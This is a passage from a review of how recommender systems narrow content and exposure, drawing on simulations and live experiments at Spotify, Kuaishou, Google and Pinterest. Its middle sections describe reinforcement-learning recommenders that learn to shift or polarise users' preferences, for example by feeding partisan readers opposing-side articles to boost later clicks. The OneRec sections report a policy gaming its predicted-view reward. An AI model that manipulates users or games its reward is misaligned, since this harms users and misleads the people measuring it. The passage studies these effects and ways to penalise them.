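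Women had contributed about a quarter of the ratings, and their profiles moved further from their original mix of genres than men's did. The next model trains on these changed profiles even though, as Mansoury and colleagues point out, the women's real preferences may not have changed.

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) is the most recent of these simulation studies and covers more algorithms. It retrained eight algorithms 50 times on four datasets of films, music and consumer products. In each round, every user picked one item at random from a list of 30. The Gini coefficient eventually rose in almost every case, although all eight algorithms are designed to cater to individual tastes. One neural model became steadily more diverse on the smallest dataset, and a graph-based model became more diverse at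 first on another dataset. Two methods of re-ranking the lists reduced popularity bias through all 50 rounds on a dense film dataset, but they often had little effect on a sparse one.

The last two simulations probably make the loop look stronger than it is, because their users choose by position in the list or at random, never by taste. A poor recommendation therefore enters the log as easily as a good one, and the model can't learn from its mistakes. But ignoring taste can't explain the whole effect, since users in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues chose partly by taste and their choices still converged.

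Real people also find things through search, friends and advertising, which adds information that the recommender didn't create, so it matters how much they rely on recommendations. Holzleitner and colleagues report that in a 2020 simulation by Zhang, Adomavicius and others, heavier reliance made the items people consumed more relevant but less varied, and slowed improvement in the system's accuracy.

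### Cautious training and the Matthew effect

The tendency of popular items to become more popular is often called the Matthew effect. In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a standard safety measure in training makes this effect worse.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on old logs without trying anything on real users. To keep the policy from exploiting overrated obscure items, engineers usually subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

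cautious reward = estimated reward − λ · uncertainty.

Suppose the estimates are 0.50 for the shampoo and 0.55 for the oil, with uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.20. The oil ranks higher without a penalty, but with λ = 0.5, the shampoo scores 0.49 and the oil 0.45. The shampoo now ranks higher because the shop has shown it more often, and showing it again reduces its uncertainty further.

Gao and colleagues add a second term that favours situations in which the old recommender had shown users many different things. To compute it, they look up what followed each recent sequence of items in the logs and take the entropy of those next recommendations. The term depends only on the user's recent history, not on the item being considered, so it works indirectly, by steering the policy away from recommendations that lead to sequences the old recommender usually followed with the same few items.

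They tested this on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people had watched nearly all of 3,327 short videos, so the real reaction to almost any recommendation is known. A simulated user leaves when a video's category has already appeared in the last four recommendations, or after 30 videos. "Dominant categories" are the most common ones, which together cover 80% of the training items:

| Training | Reward per video | Videos watched | Total reward | Share from dominant categories |
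| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36% |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.89 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48% |
| Uncertainty penalty and entropy term | 0.77 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 38% |

The uncertainty penalty made each recommendation better, but more of the recommendations came from the dominant categories, and users left sooner. Adding the entropy term brought the dominant categories' share almost back to its level without the penalty. The large gain in total reward is weaker evidence, because the rule for when users leave directly penalizes repetition. On a second dataset, total reward rose only from 10.9 to 11.9.

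Logs from Kuaishou and the music service Last.fm provide some evidence that real people dislike repetition. Among people with similar levels of activity, those whose viewing or listening was more repetitive on a given day were generally less likely to return the next day. But people who are losing interest may also explore less, so repetition isn't necessarily the cause.

### Tastes that change with exposure

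The loop becomes stronger if seeing an item changes how much people like it. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in an item as a number that can grow or fall without limit. In the paper's simulation, an interest of 0 means a 50% chance of a click and an interest of 1 means 73%. A click changes the interest by a small amount that differs between items, and a display without a click changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

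For an item with a step of +0.01, an interest of 1 therefore changes by an average of 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01 = +0.0046 per display, and an interest of −1 changes by −0.0046. Mild liking grows into enthusiasm and mild dislike into aversion. Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate if interest eventually moves beyond any given distance from its starting point. They prove that this happens under mild conditions if the platform keeps showing the item forever.

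The simulations compared five recommenders, each choosing 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Interests moved fastest when the recommender was told which items were most self-reinforcing, and next fastest when it was given the user's exact current interests. They moved more slowly with two algorithms that learn by trying items out, and slowest with random choice. So in this model, a more accurate recommender narrows people's interests faster. Adding a little randomness to the recommender that was given the user's interests sped up the narrowing, because it led to the selection of more strongly self-reinforcing items. Adding more randomness slowed the narrowing.

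Adding new items helped more. When the catalogue grew linearly over time, users' interests stopped drifting without limit under random choice and both learning algorithms, but not under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge.

These results depend on the assumption that clicks reinforce interest without limit. People also get bored, and if interest drifts back towards a stable level, the process doesn't degenerate no matter how often the platform shows the item. Jiang and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence from real services, including a study of Facebook in which people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the political views they saw.

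### Rewards for making people predictable

In the simulations so far, changes in taste are a side effect, but they can also become a way to earn reward. A system trained to maximise each click separately gets no reward for changing what people will want later. But if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a system trained on engagement over weeks is rewarded for shifting people toward them.

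In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed how such an incentive can arise without anyone rewarding long-term results. Suppose a recommender predicts the clicks of half its users with 80% accuracy and those of the other half with 40%, for an average of 60%. If the second half leaves the platform, average accuracy rises to 80% even though no prediction has improved. Training that treats every prediction separately doesn't reward driving these users away. But if engineers train several versions side by side and keep the most accurate, they may select one that drove the less predictable users away.

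One study simulated a small news site where showing readers a type of article increases their interest in it, and readers who dislike the top article visit less. It trained 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Over 20 trials, this selection made predictions more accurate, but readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster than with ordinary training. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Moving recommenders between copies of the site, so that none would benefit from its own influence, had removed the incentive to influence readers in simpler tests but did not work well here.

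A platform that repeatedly keeps whichever ranking retains the most users makes a similar selection, so training each version only on immediate clicks may not be enough to rule out the incentive.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system with an explicit long-term reward. It makes 30 recommendations to each simulated reader, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and earns a point per click. Drawing on research into polarisation, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisan readers more attached to their own side.

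A hypothetical example shows why a policy might exploit this. A left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so recommending a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. If the right-wing article also raises her later chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 2 percentage points, it adds 0.02 expected clicks for each left-wing article recommended later. Provoking her this way therefore increases total expected clicks if more than 15 such recommendations remain.

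The learned policy behaved much like this. It first tested the reader's leanings, then showed left-wing and right-wing readers mostly articles from the opposing side, and switched to their own side for about the second half of the session. It didn't do this with centrists, whose tastes couldn't be shifted in this way. A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the best source, earned about as much. Manipulation therefore brought little benefit even in this setting, yet training kept converging on it.

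Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to detect and penalise such changes before deployment. They simulated users whose choices are more predictable when they hold certain preferences. They then scored each recommender by engagement under the preferences users ended up with, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations:

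| Training | Preferences users ended up with | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for long-term engagement drove most users towards the same narrow range of preferences. It scored best by the usual measure, but the value of users' choices was slightly negative when judged by their original tastes. The penalised version did well on the other two scores, as expected, because its reward included them. However, it reduced engagement by about 30%, a noticeable loss for a commercial platform. Real platforms can't observe preferences directly, but a version trained on a model of users learned from 7,500 past sessions did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves.

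All the evidence for deliberate-looking manipulation of this kind comes from simulations designed so that the recommender could influence users and was rewarded for doing so. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting where reinforcement learning would produce this behaviour, and that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. The LLM recommenders in earlier sections are mostly rewarded only for the next item, so the incentive to influence users doesn't explain their loss of variety. It is more relevant to systems that optimise for return visits or whole sessions.

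Penalising changes in taste has a drawback, because people also change for good reasons. A recommender that holds someone to last year's tastes would serve her badly if she has since discovered an interest in politics. Random recommendations give only a rough estimate of how tastes would develop without the algorithm, since few people would choose what to read at random.

### What creators make

Rankings also influence which items get made. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) treat creators as players in an "exposure game", each choosing what to make to reach as many users as possible. They found that the variety of content depends strongly on how much the algorithm explores, meaning how often it shows items other than its best guess.

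A small invented game shows how exploration can reduce variety. Three makers each sell one product to ten shoppers, of whom six want shampoo and four want hair oil. The shop shows each shopper one product, and a product of the kind she wants is w times as likely to appear as one of the other kind. If all three makers sell shampoo, each gets 3.33 displays. If one of them switches to oil, it gets

4 · w ÷ (w + 2) + 6 ÷ (2w + 1).

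With w = 10, this is 3.62, so switching is worthwhile. With w = 3, the shop explores more and it falls to 3.26, so all three keep making shampoo and the four oil lovers have nothing to buy. Jiang and colleagues recommended random exploration to slow the narrowing of interests, but it could leave less variety to explore if creators respond as in this game.

The cost of production matters as well. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), whether producers specialise depends on how much users differ and on how expensive it is to be good at everything at once. Suppose half of the shoppers want a gentle shampoo and half a fragrant one, and a product costs

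(gentleness² + fragrance²)^(β/2).

A shampoo that scores 1 on one quality and 0 on the other costs 1 to make and satisfies half of the shoppers. One that scores 1 on both costs 2^(β/2) and satisfies all of them. With β = 1, the all-round shampoo costs only 1.41, so producers do better by making it, and their products converge. With β = 4, it costs 4, so they do better by specialising.

Uniform content can still take account of minority tastes. When all producers in the model settle on one genre, they choose the one that gives the highest result when users' individual benefits are multiplied together. If two of three users want gentleness and one wants fragrance, and the squares of the two qualities must add up to 1, that genre has a gentleness of 0.82 and a fragrance of 0.58. Specialisation has a drawback too, because producers who compete less directly can earn a profit that stronger competition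 would have removed.

Creators can also raise their engagement with tricks such as clickbait. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks. The two tend to rise together, a pattern the paper also finds in Twitter data, possibly because readers tolerate irritating tricks only if the content is good enough. This could explain why the paper finds that average quality can fall when tricks take more effort. If creators cut their tricks from 3 units to 1, they may need only 1 unit of quality instead of 3 to keep their readers, who end up no better off.

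The paper also proves that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations. Because creators respond to the ranking, ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Both results assume that every creator understands the ranking and has already found the best response to it, whereas real creators have to guess. The Twitter data support only the link between tricks and quality, and that link could have other causes.

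A platform may also favour certain creators on purpose. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) analyses a platform funded by advertising, where exposure motivates creators to produce more. The platform's best algorithm sometimes recommends content that viewers would be better off skipping, because the attention encourages production that draws in more viewers later. As creators' ability declines, their exposure drops abruptly at what the paper calls an "attention cliff". Even a platform with complete information would divide attention this way, so better prediction of viewers' tastes wouldn't remove the inequality.

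### Wider for each person, narrower for the market

In 2009, the economists Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar argued that a recommender can introduce people to products new to them while pushing everyone towards the same ones, because it has little basis for recommending products with few past sales. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) cites their work as evidence that displayed items gain popularity at the expense of others, and concludes that recommenders naturally tend towards unfairness.

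Suppose 100 shoppers each buy only one product, and no two buy the same one. If the shop persuades them all to make every fifth purchase the same shampoo, each person now buys two products instead of one, but the shampoo goes from nothing to 20% of sales. If the shop later learns each shopper's favourite and recommends only that, everyone may go back to buying one product, and sales are again spread evenly over 100.

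The variety one person sees depends on how far recommendations depart from her own habits, while variety across the market depends on whether different people get the same recommendations. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the first can rise while the second falls, because the most able creators reach audiences beyond their own category. A viewer who mostly watches cooking might then see more music and sport, all of it from a few stars.

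People's choices can also become more alike without sales becoming concentrated on a few items to the same extent. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, an algorithm that matches items to users by their attributes made similar users converge about as much as matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering, but matrix factorisation left consumption more unequal across items. For example, if 50 shoppers all buy the same five oils and another 50 all buy the same five soaps, each shopper's purchases match those of their nearest neighbour, and sales are spread over ten products. If all 100 buy the same five shampoos, each shopper still matches their nearest neighbour, but only five products sell.

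The claim that recommenders reduce diversity is therefore too vague to test. In these models, individual and market diversity can change in the same direction or in opposite directions, depending on how people shopped before, how well the algorithm can distinguish between them and how often they follow its recommendations. Those factors can only be determined by measuring real shoppers' behavior.

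## What live platforms have measured

On a live platform, engineers can randomly assign each user to one of two recommenders and compare how the groups behave. Platforms' own staff run nearly all of these experiments and decide what to publish. They usually report clicks, viewing time and retention, and only occasionally how many different items people saw or how new creators fared.

### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

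Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed an experiment with 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, a shelf near the top of the app's Home screen suggested ten podcasts to each user. One group saw the podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age band and country. The other saw podcasts chosen by a neural network based on each user's music listening and demographic details.

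Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed by 28.9%, mostly because more people tried one. To measure variety, the researchers calculated the entropy of each listener's streams over 13 categories:

H = −Σ s(c) · ln s(c),

where s(c) is the share of streams in category c. Listening to one category gives 0, and an even split between two gives 0.69. Among people who streamed anything, H was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions. At the same time, listeners became less alike. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories lies from the group's average mix rose by 6.0%. This is the reverse of the pattern that Fleder and Hosanagar described, in which each person's choices widen while the market narrows.

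The second result depends heavily on the comparison group, in which everyone of the same gender, age band and country got the same ten popular podcasts. Almost any personalisation would have made listeners less alike than that. The measure is also based on podcast categories, so it can rise even if streams concentrate on fewer podcasts.

The fall in individual variety is less certain than it looks. The personalised shelf attracted extra listeners, so the people who streamed podcasts in the two groups weren't comparable. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with or without personalisation, and still found a decline. But people who listened only because of personalisation streamed about 1.5 podcasts on average. A podcast with two category tags counts as half a stream in each category, so for many listeners H depends largely on how many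 tags one podcast has.

Streams from other parts of the app, where the shelf didn't appear, rose by 10.5%, and their entropy fell by 3.3%. The suggestions may have changed what people looked for, although some listeners may just have used search to return to a podcast they had found on the shelf.

A field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) had the opposite result. According to Holtz and colleagues, introducing a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or raised it, and lowered diversity across users. The two experiments used different algorithms and settings, and Lee and Hosanagar measured the diversity of sales instead of categories.

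### Kuaishou's preference score

Spotify's experiment tested personalisation, not reward training. For reward training, the most detailed public record comes from Kuaishou, whose OneRec system generates codes for short videos. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, its main reward is a learned number called the P-Score. A neural network has one branch for each kind of behaviour, such as a long view, a like or a comment, and a final layer combines them into a score p between 0 and 1. Training compares p with the record of every behaviour b, where y(b) is 1 if it happened and 0 if not:

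loss = −Σ w(b) · [y(b) · ln p + (1 − y(b)) · ln(1 − p)].

The P-Score formula uses weights w(b) that Kuaishou's engineers set by hand and that are the same for every user, though they present the method as more personal than adding up predictions with fixed weights. The p that minimises the expected loss is the weighted average of the probabilities of the behaviours. If a viewer has a 50% chance of watching a video for long, a 10% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of commenting, equal weights give (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.20. The P-Score therefore predicts engagement and doesn't measure variety or whether people are glad they watched.

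The main live test gave OneRec to 5% of users on Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite for a week. Time spent in the app rose by 0.54% and 1.24% respectively, and a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.05% and 0.08%. However, OneRec replaced only the recommendations that Kuaishou saves from users' earlier requests and serves at busy times. Compared with a group that always got fresh recommendations from the older system, time spent in the app was 0.20% and 0.55% higher.

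These gains also depended on using a reward model again to select from OneRec's output. Without that selection, app time was almost the same as with the older system (+0.01% and +0.06%), and likes fell by 2.0% and 2.6%.

### Higher predicted views, fewer videos watched

To study reinforcement learning more closely, the engineers replaced the P-Score with a single reward, the predicted chance that a user views the video. They compared two sources of training candidates, the pre-trained model and the current policy. The last three columns show the change from Kuaishou's older system:

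| Source of candidates | Predicted view rate | Watch time | App time | Videos viewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trained model | 0.2262 | +5.35% | +1.51% | −13.51% |
| Current policy | 0.2389 | +6.19% | +1.56% | −13.89% |

In the *OneRec Technical Report*, training on the policy's own candidates raised the predicted view rate by 5.61% but time spent in the app by only 0.04%, less than the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as statistically significant. The report calls this slight reward hacking and attributes it to how the reward was defined.

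This is a mild case because watch time rose by about 0.8%, so the extra reward came with some real gain, and app time didn't fall. Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking would require a fall if app time were the true objective. App time is also an engagement measure, so the experiment can't show whether viewers benefited.

The large fall in videos viewed is more striking, but reinforcement learning caused only part of it. The engineers repeated the test with different numbers of candidates at serving time:

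| Candidates | Watch time, before RL | Watch time, after RL | Videos viewed, before RL | Videos viewed, after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | +1.62% | +3.17% | −4.18% | −9.87% |
| 128 | +4.61% | +5.22% | −12.75% | −15.06% |
| 512 | +6.32% | +5.88% | −15.54% | −13.88% |

With 128 candidates, about 85% of the fall had occurred before reinforcement learning. With 512, reinforcement learning slightly reversed the fall. Reinforcement learning accounted for more than half of the fall only with 32 candidates.

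The predicted view rate also rose with the number of candidates, from 0.1978 with 32 to 0.2444 with 512, before any reinforcement learning. This suggests that the system was picking the candidates with the highest predictions. Picking the best of 512 candidates by a flawed score favours those the score overrates, much as training on the score does, so leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem.

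With 128 candidates and reinforcement learning, people watched 5.2% longer in total but viewed 15.1% fewer videos, so average time per video rose by about 24%. That leaves fewer views to divide among creators, but it doesn't necessarily reduce variety, since someone might watch ten different videos instead of twelve similar ones.

Training OneRec on a broader reward, the P-Score, avoided this side effect. Compared with OneRec without that reward, videos viewed rose by 0.17% on Kuaishou and 0.35% on Kuaishou Lite, and app time rose by 0.26% and 0.22%, respectively.

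Another Kuaishou team has since applied a reward only at serving time, in live-stream recommendations. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, leave the trained recommender unchanged and rank each possible next code j by

ln P(j) + R(j) ÷ β,

where P(j) is the recommender's probability for the code, R(j) is a reward model's score and a smaller β gives the reward more influence. This is the same trade-off as in reward training with a KL penalty, but engineers can change the reward without retraining the recommender.

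In offline tests, GRPO raised the predicted click rate by 1.95% while the hit rate fell by 0.40%, and DPO raised the predicted click rate by 0.97% while the hit rate fell by 0.69%. Using predicted clicks to guide the choice of codes raised the predicted click rate by 3.23%, while the hit rate fell from 0.827 to 0.823. A reward that combined several behaviours raised the hit rate to 0.836.

In a two-week live test of the click-guided version, the click rate rose by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%. The click rate rose despite the lower offline hit rate, perhaps because the hit rate measures agreement with what the old system showed. Yang and colleagues didn't report whether new streamers gained or lost viewers.

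### Reposted clips

Many accounts on Kuaishou repost and trim other people's videos in the hope of going viral, and the quality is uneven. Without filters on its output, the recommender OneRec gave these videos a significantly larger share of exposure than before. Its engineers worried that this could harm the platform, even though OneRec was improving the usual business metrics.

They set a target share for this content and, whenever it was exceeded, multiplied the videos' P-Scores by a factor α between 0 and 1. Suppose four candidates score 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and the first is a reposted clip. Without the discount, GRPO would give the clip an advantage of +1.34. With α = 0.5, its score falls to 0.15 and its advantage to −0.90, so training makes it less probable. Reposted clips keep their order relative to one another because they all get the same discount.

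The discount cut the exposure of such content by 9.59%, while watch time and app time stayed stable. This suggests that the engagement reward had been promoting videos that the platform could show less often with little effect on either measure. The *OneRec Technical Report* doesn't give the size of the original increase, so the discount may have reversed all of it or only a small part. It also doesn't report who received the freed exposure. The method works only if someone first notices the problem and a classifier can identify the videos.

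### Real feedback against a reward model

For OneRec-V2, released in August 2025, Kuaishou's engineers replaced the reward model's score with a reward based on actual viewing. As described earlier, this reward compares each viewing with the same user's viewings of videos of similar length. The engineers argued that this change avoids reward hacking. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* contains two experiments that help test this claim.

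In one experiment, engineers trained the recommender on users' real reactions to videos that the older system had recommended. On the main Kuaishou app, watch time rose by 1.05% compared with the first OneRec, but comments fell by 4.98% and videos viewed by 0.90%. On Kuaishou Lite, comments fell by 4.86% and videos viewed by 2.23%. The training used no reward model, so errors in a reward model can't explain these losses. Rewarding viewing time moved the system towards longer viewing at the expense of comments and the number of videos viewed.

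When OneRec also trained on users' reactions to its own recommendations, the losses became gains. Comments rose by 6.39% and 5.07%, and videos viewed by 0.72% and 0.58%. The amount of training data was about the same, so these reactions seem to have helped the policy.

The other experiment compared the two kinds of reward directly, using V2's new architecture. All changes are relative to the first OneRec:

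| Measure | Kuaishou: reward model | Kuaishou: real feedback | Kuaishou: both | Lite: reward model | Lite: real feedback | Lite: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App time | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% | +0.16% | +0.21% | +0.21% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% | +0.50% | +0.17% | −0.40% |
| Videos viewed | +0.51% | +0.65% | +0.65% | +0.46% | +0.06% | +0.08% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
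| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

The reward based on real feedback led to slightly more app time than the reward model, but the differences of 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points are smaller than the 0.1% that Kuaishou counts as significant. The reward model led to many more likes and comments, which is unsurprising because its score covers several behaviours, while the feedback reward mostly measures viewing time.

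The comparison changes both what the system rewards and whether the reward is real or predicted, so it doesn't show that real feedback reduces reward hacking. None of these measures can detect the remaining gap between what people watch and what benefits them.

### Fewer views for new videos

The version of V2 that Kuaishou launched used only real feedback. With V2 handling part of the traffic, app time rose by 0.47% on the main app and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite. In a separate test, the engineers let V2 answer every request from 1% of users:

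| Measure | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App time | +0.4% | +1.0% |
| Likes | +15.0% | +12.8% |
| Comments | +29.2% | +17.0% |
| Forwards | +24.7% | +31.0% |
| Views of new videos | −44.7% | −36.7% |
| Cluster density | +11.7% | +7.9% |

Engagement clearly improved, but views of new videos fell by more than a third on both apps. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* doesn't define cluster density but lists its increase as a concern, so a higher value presumably means that recommendations concentrate on fewer groups of similar videos.

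The gap can't be attributed to the reward alone, because V2 also has a different architecture and the launched version reads a much longer viewing history than the first OneRec originally did. The engineers don't say whether the comparison group got all its recommendations from the first OneRec. If the older pipeline still supplied some of them, its separate measures for promoting new videos could explain part of the gap.

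The reward may still have contributed, because it reinforces only videos that people have already watched for unusually long, and new videos have had few chances to be watched. A test that changed only the reward and counted views of new videos would show whether it contributed, but Kuaishou hasn't published one.

The test may understate the loss, because the other 99% of users still watched new videos and their reactions gave V2 data about those videos. If everyone used V2, new videos would start with less data.

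### Google's tests of exploration

Information shared between the test and comparison groups is a general problem for experiments on new content. Suppose a recommender shows unknown videos to a test group and finds a good one. The system then starts recommending that video to the comparison group too, and the difference between the groups disappears.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users. 5% of users saw only 5% of the catalogue, a comparison group saw a different 5%, and all videos by one creator stayed together. They ran the experiment at Google on an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users, presumably YouTube. The treatment reserved some places for new and rarely watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for these places and had to compete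 normally.

The researchers then counted the videos that succeeded after the help ended:

| Positive reactions after the help ended | Change in number of videos |
| --- | --- |
| More than 100 within 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 within 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 within 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million within 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million within 3 months | +53.8% |

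The old recommender had therefore been missing future hits as well as niche videos. The seven-day gap widened during the experiment, and the researchers found that creators in the treatment group made more videos that later found an audience.

Su and colleagues tested whether a larger catalogue matters to viewers by randomly hiding part of it from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time and was roughly proportional to the number of discoverable videos lost. The study counted users as satisfied based on a model's predictions of survey answers. Randomly hiding videos also removes established favourites, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the value of the videos that exploration adds.

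A six-week test measured the effect of exploration on users more directly. The ranking model normally sorts videos by a single prediction. In the test, it drew each video's score at random from a range of plausible values, which was wider for new and unpopular videos. Suppose an old video scores 0.60, give or take 0.01, and a new one 0.55, give or take 0.10. Sorting by the predictions would always put the old video first, but sorting by random draws puts the new one first about 31% of the time.

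Positive reactions to videos less than three days old rose by 2.55%, and the number of topics to which a user reacted positively rose by 1.25%. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. Exploration therefore increased variety for individual users without an obvious downside, although the researchers note that such tests often show neutral or negative short-term effects on engagement.

### YouTube Music: new releases, unfamiliar music and diversity

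Different ways of helping neglected items can work against each other. Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Loop*, tested six changes on the home page of YouTube Music, each for two weeks with millions of daily visitors. The table shows five of the tests, with changes in engagement for the first three measures. A dash means no statistically significant change:

| Change | Releases up to 1 day old | Releases up to 7 days old | Music new to the user | Artist diversity |
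| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boost recent releases | – | – | – | – |
| Correct for screen position | – | −3.39% | +4.70% | +0.79% |
| Estimate uncertainty but don't use it | +5.32% | +1.87% | – | – |
| Boost uncertain items | +7.75% | +3.30% | – | −0.95% |
| Train more on uncertain items | +4.33% | – | −1.46% | +0.17% |

Multiplying the scores of recent releases by a bonus increased their exposure at first, but the effect vanished within days. Many people didn't click on the extra releases, so the rest of the system demoted them, and the ranking model also retrained on those results. A test lasting one or two days would have suggested that the bonus worked.

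The engineers correct for screen position by adding a small network during training that learns how much position and device contribute to clicks, and they leave it out when ranking. Exposure for the least-shown fifth of items rose by 9.2%, but engagement with releases from the past week fell. The researchers think it fell because the correction removed a popularity bias that had helped new songs by famous artists.

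Boosting items with uncertain predictions helped new releases the most. But adding the part of the model that estimates uncertainty, without using its output, produced more than half of that gain, and the researchers can't fully explain why. The boost also narrowed the range of artists, so whether a platform would choose this method depends on whether it measures artist diversity or only new releases.

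The researchers also combined the position correction with extra training on uncertain items. The combination shifted more exposure to rarely shown items than either change alone, but the gain for day-old releases was no longer statistically significant, and overall engagement on the home page fell by 0.43%.

### New content and creators in other live tests

Pinterest took the opposite approach to adding a single boost and changed every stage of its recommender. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, report 350% more displays of new content since 2024. One of the changes randomly hides an item's past engagement during training, so that the model relies more on the content itself. Another adds a bonus for items that few people have seen:

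bonus = α ÷ √(1 + β · displays).

With α = 1 and β = 0.01, an item with no displays gets a bonus of 1, one with 300 gets 0.5, and one with 9,900 gets 0.1.

To measure the long-term value of new content, Pinterest shows one group of users only content created before the experiment began. The other group also gets new content, but Pinterest removes an equal amount at random to keep the total the same. In 2025, new content increased shopping sessions by 18.5%, several times its effect on other sessions. This is good evidence that new items are valuable to shoppers beyond making the catalogue larger.

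On Pinterest, the number of successful content providers, defined as those whose share of all engagement exceeds a threshold, rose by 99% from 2024 to 2025. Because this figure compares two years rather than two randomly chosen groups, growth in the number of providers or other changes at the company could account for some of the rise. The figure also doesn't show what happened to providers far below the threshold.

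*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) describes a three-week live test of a method that accounts for creators' responses. Displays of creators' content within two hours of posting rose 3.7%, and the platform's main measure of user benefit rose 1.13%. The number of daily active creators rose 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers, but only 0.06% among the rest. Among the larger creators, the weekly change went from −0.2% to +0.24% and then +0.48%, so three weeks may have been too short to see the full response.

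## Who loses exposure or gets worse recommendations

Live tests mostly report averages over all users or all creators, and an average can improve while a particular group loses.

### People with unusual tastes

*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues, 2019) used the film ratings of about 6,000 MovieLens users to examine how popularity bias affects different users. The study counted the most-rated 20% of films as popular and sorted users by the share of their rated films that were popular. Niche users were the fifth with the lowest share, and more than half of the films they rated were outside the popular group. Blockbuster-focused users were the fifth with the highest share, which averaged more than 85%. Everyone else counted as diverse.

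The researchers tuned four common algorithms to similar accuracy and had each one recommend ten films per user. They defined a film's popularity as the share of users who had rated it, and calculated for each group

ΔGAP = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of rated films) ÷ average popularity of rated films.

A ΔGAP of 0 means that the recommended films are as popular as the films people had chosen to rate. All four algorithms recommended films to every group that were more popular than the ones its members had rated, and ΔGAP was always highest for niche users. Niche users had also rated the most films, so a lack of data about them doesn't explain the mismatch.

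ΔGAP makes the difference between groups look larger than it is because it divides the increase in popularity by each group's starting average. Suppose the average popularity of rated films is 0.10 for niche users and 0.25 for blockbuster fans. If the average for recommended films is 0.10 higher for both groups, ΔGAP is 1 for niche users and 0.4 for blockbuster fans. ΔGAP also doesn't measure whether people liked their recommendations.

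Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, repeated the analysis on 3,000 Last.fm users, and the ΔGAP result mostly disappeared. Of the algorithms tested, only a baseline that recommends the most popular artists to everyone showed a clear difference between groups. They suggest this is because the catalogue was much larger, with 352,805 artists.

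Four personalised algorithms that predicted how much each user would listen to an artist all made their largest errors for the 1,000 users with the least mainstream tastes. Those errors were 17% to 27% larger than for users with middling tastes, but only 3% to 8% larger than for the most mainstream users. The middle group may have had the smallest errors because its members had listened to more artists, about 715 each compared with around 500 in the other groups. Unusual taste therefore accounts for only part of the gap. The most accurate algorithm also had the weakest popularity bias of the four, so reducing the bias needn't make predictions less accurate.

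Better personalisation doesn't reliably reduce unfair popularity bias. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Dehghan, 2022) compared nine algorithms on the Book-Crossing dataset. For readers with diverse tastes and readers who favour bestsellers, the algorithms that personalised most strongly also had more unfair popularity bias.

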